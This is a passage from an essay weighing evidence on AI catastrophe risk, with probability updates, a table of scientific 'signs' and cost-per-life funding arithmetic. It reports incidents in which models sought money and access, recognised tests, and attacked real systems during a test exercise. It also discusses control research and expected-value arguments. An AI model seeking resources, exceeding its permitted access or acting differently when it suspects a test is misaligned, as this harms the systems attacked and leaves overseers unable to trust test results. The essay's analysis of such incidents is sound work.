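Theorists worried about AI catastrophe had predicted some of this behaviour well in advance. Since at least 2008, they had argued that a capable system would seek money and access because both are useful for almost any goal. Mythos 5 looked for both in order to complete a test exercise. The theorists had also warned that models would learn to recognise tests, which would make good results less informative.

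Their more alarming predictions did not come true in these incidents. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to avoid oversight. The models were recklessly pursuing a task people had given them.

The results also fit part of the sceptics' view. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect accidents with ordinary causes that engineers can fix. Properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, and later models misbehaved less often. But the sceptical superforecasters had not expected AI to become this capable so soon. And although a configuration mistake explains how the models reached real systems, it doesn't explain why they attacked them.

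Hardly anyone had stated these predictions precisely enough to score, so we can only guess how strongly the incidents should count as evidence. Suppose they were three times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it is not. The worried group's estimate would then rise from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent, and the sceptics' from 0.12 per cent to about 0.36 per cent. Both groups could respond reasonably to the same evidence and end up further apart in percentage points.

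A ratio of three may be too high. Hubinger argues that today's models tell us little about the dangers of much more capable ones. If he is right, the behaviour of current models, whether good or bad, is only weak evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen later.

### Applying the signs

The six signs from the historical cases give different results for two claims that people often treat as one.

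| Sign | AI systems can seriously harm people against their developers' wishes | AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| New predictions confirmed | Yes: seeking money and access | Only for early steps in the argument |
| Effect grows with better instruments | Mixed: closer study made the incidents look worse, but newer models attacked less | Does not apply |
| Critics can run the test | Partly: companies control the best models and much of the evidence | Hardly |
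| Supporters name a result that would change their minds | Implied: capable models that stay within limits even when they don't suspect a test | Some did, for 2030 |
| Allies outside the group | Yes | Some |
| Mechanism consistent with known science | Yes | Disputed |

The first claim now has good evidence behind it, much of it from a company with reasons to hide it. The second depends on several further steps that nobody has observed. That doesn't make it unscientific, since Wegener's theory also went untested for decades, but it does not justify Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent. Cotra (2026), a risk researcher who is herself worried about AI, calls the science of how people might lose control of it "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* and says there are no settled ways to measure the danger. If she is right, that is also a reason to doubt anyone who is sure the risk is negligible.

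Some people in the field probably hold the belief partly because it is rewarding. That is a reason to ignore their confidence, as it would be for any other group, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the incidents and the published experiments.

### Research without high confidence

A funder does not need to share the worried group's estimate to pay for research. If the sceptics are right that the chance of catastrophe is 0.12 per cent, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is still 9.6 million. A $1 billion research programme that reduced the risk by one-hundredth of its size would save 96,000 lives in expectation, at about $10,000 each. At the worried group's estimate of 20 per cent, it would save 16 million lives at about $60 each. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study similarly wrote that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most people dying were both "too damn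 high".

The weakest number in this calculation is the one-hundredth reduction in risk, which is invented. If the true figure were a hundred times smaller, each life would cost about $1 million at the sceptics' estimate. That is less than American regulators are often willing to spend to prevent a death, but far more than a good health charity needs. So a funder choosing between AI safety and malaria nets has to ask whether the research would reduce the risk at all, and learning whether the risk is 1 or 20 per cent won't answer that.

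Some work on AI safety could increase the risk of catastrophe. Early warnings helped inspire companies that now compete to build the technology, and research that makes models easier to control also makes them more commercially useful. With such high stakes, a small increase in risk matters as much as an equally small reduction. The possibility of harm is a better argument against a particular grant than doubts about the applicants' sincerity, and a funder can assess it without first deciding whether catastrophe is likely.

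Some proposals require high confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop all work on superintelligence, if necessary by bombing data centres. If they are right about the odds, that might be worth the risk of war, but at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent, the bombing could easily be more dangerous than the AI. The evidence of 2026 supports paying for better tests, independent access to the strongest models and research on controlling them. It also gives governments reason to prepare to slow development if test results get worse, which would do far less harm than a permanent ban if the fear turned out to be mistaken.
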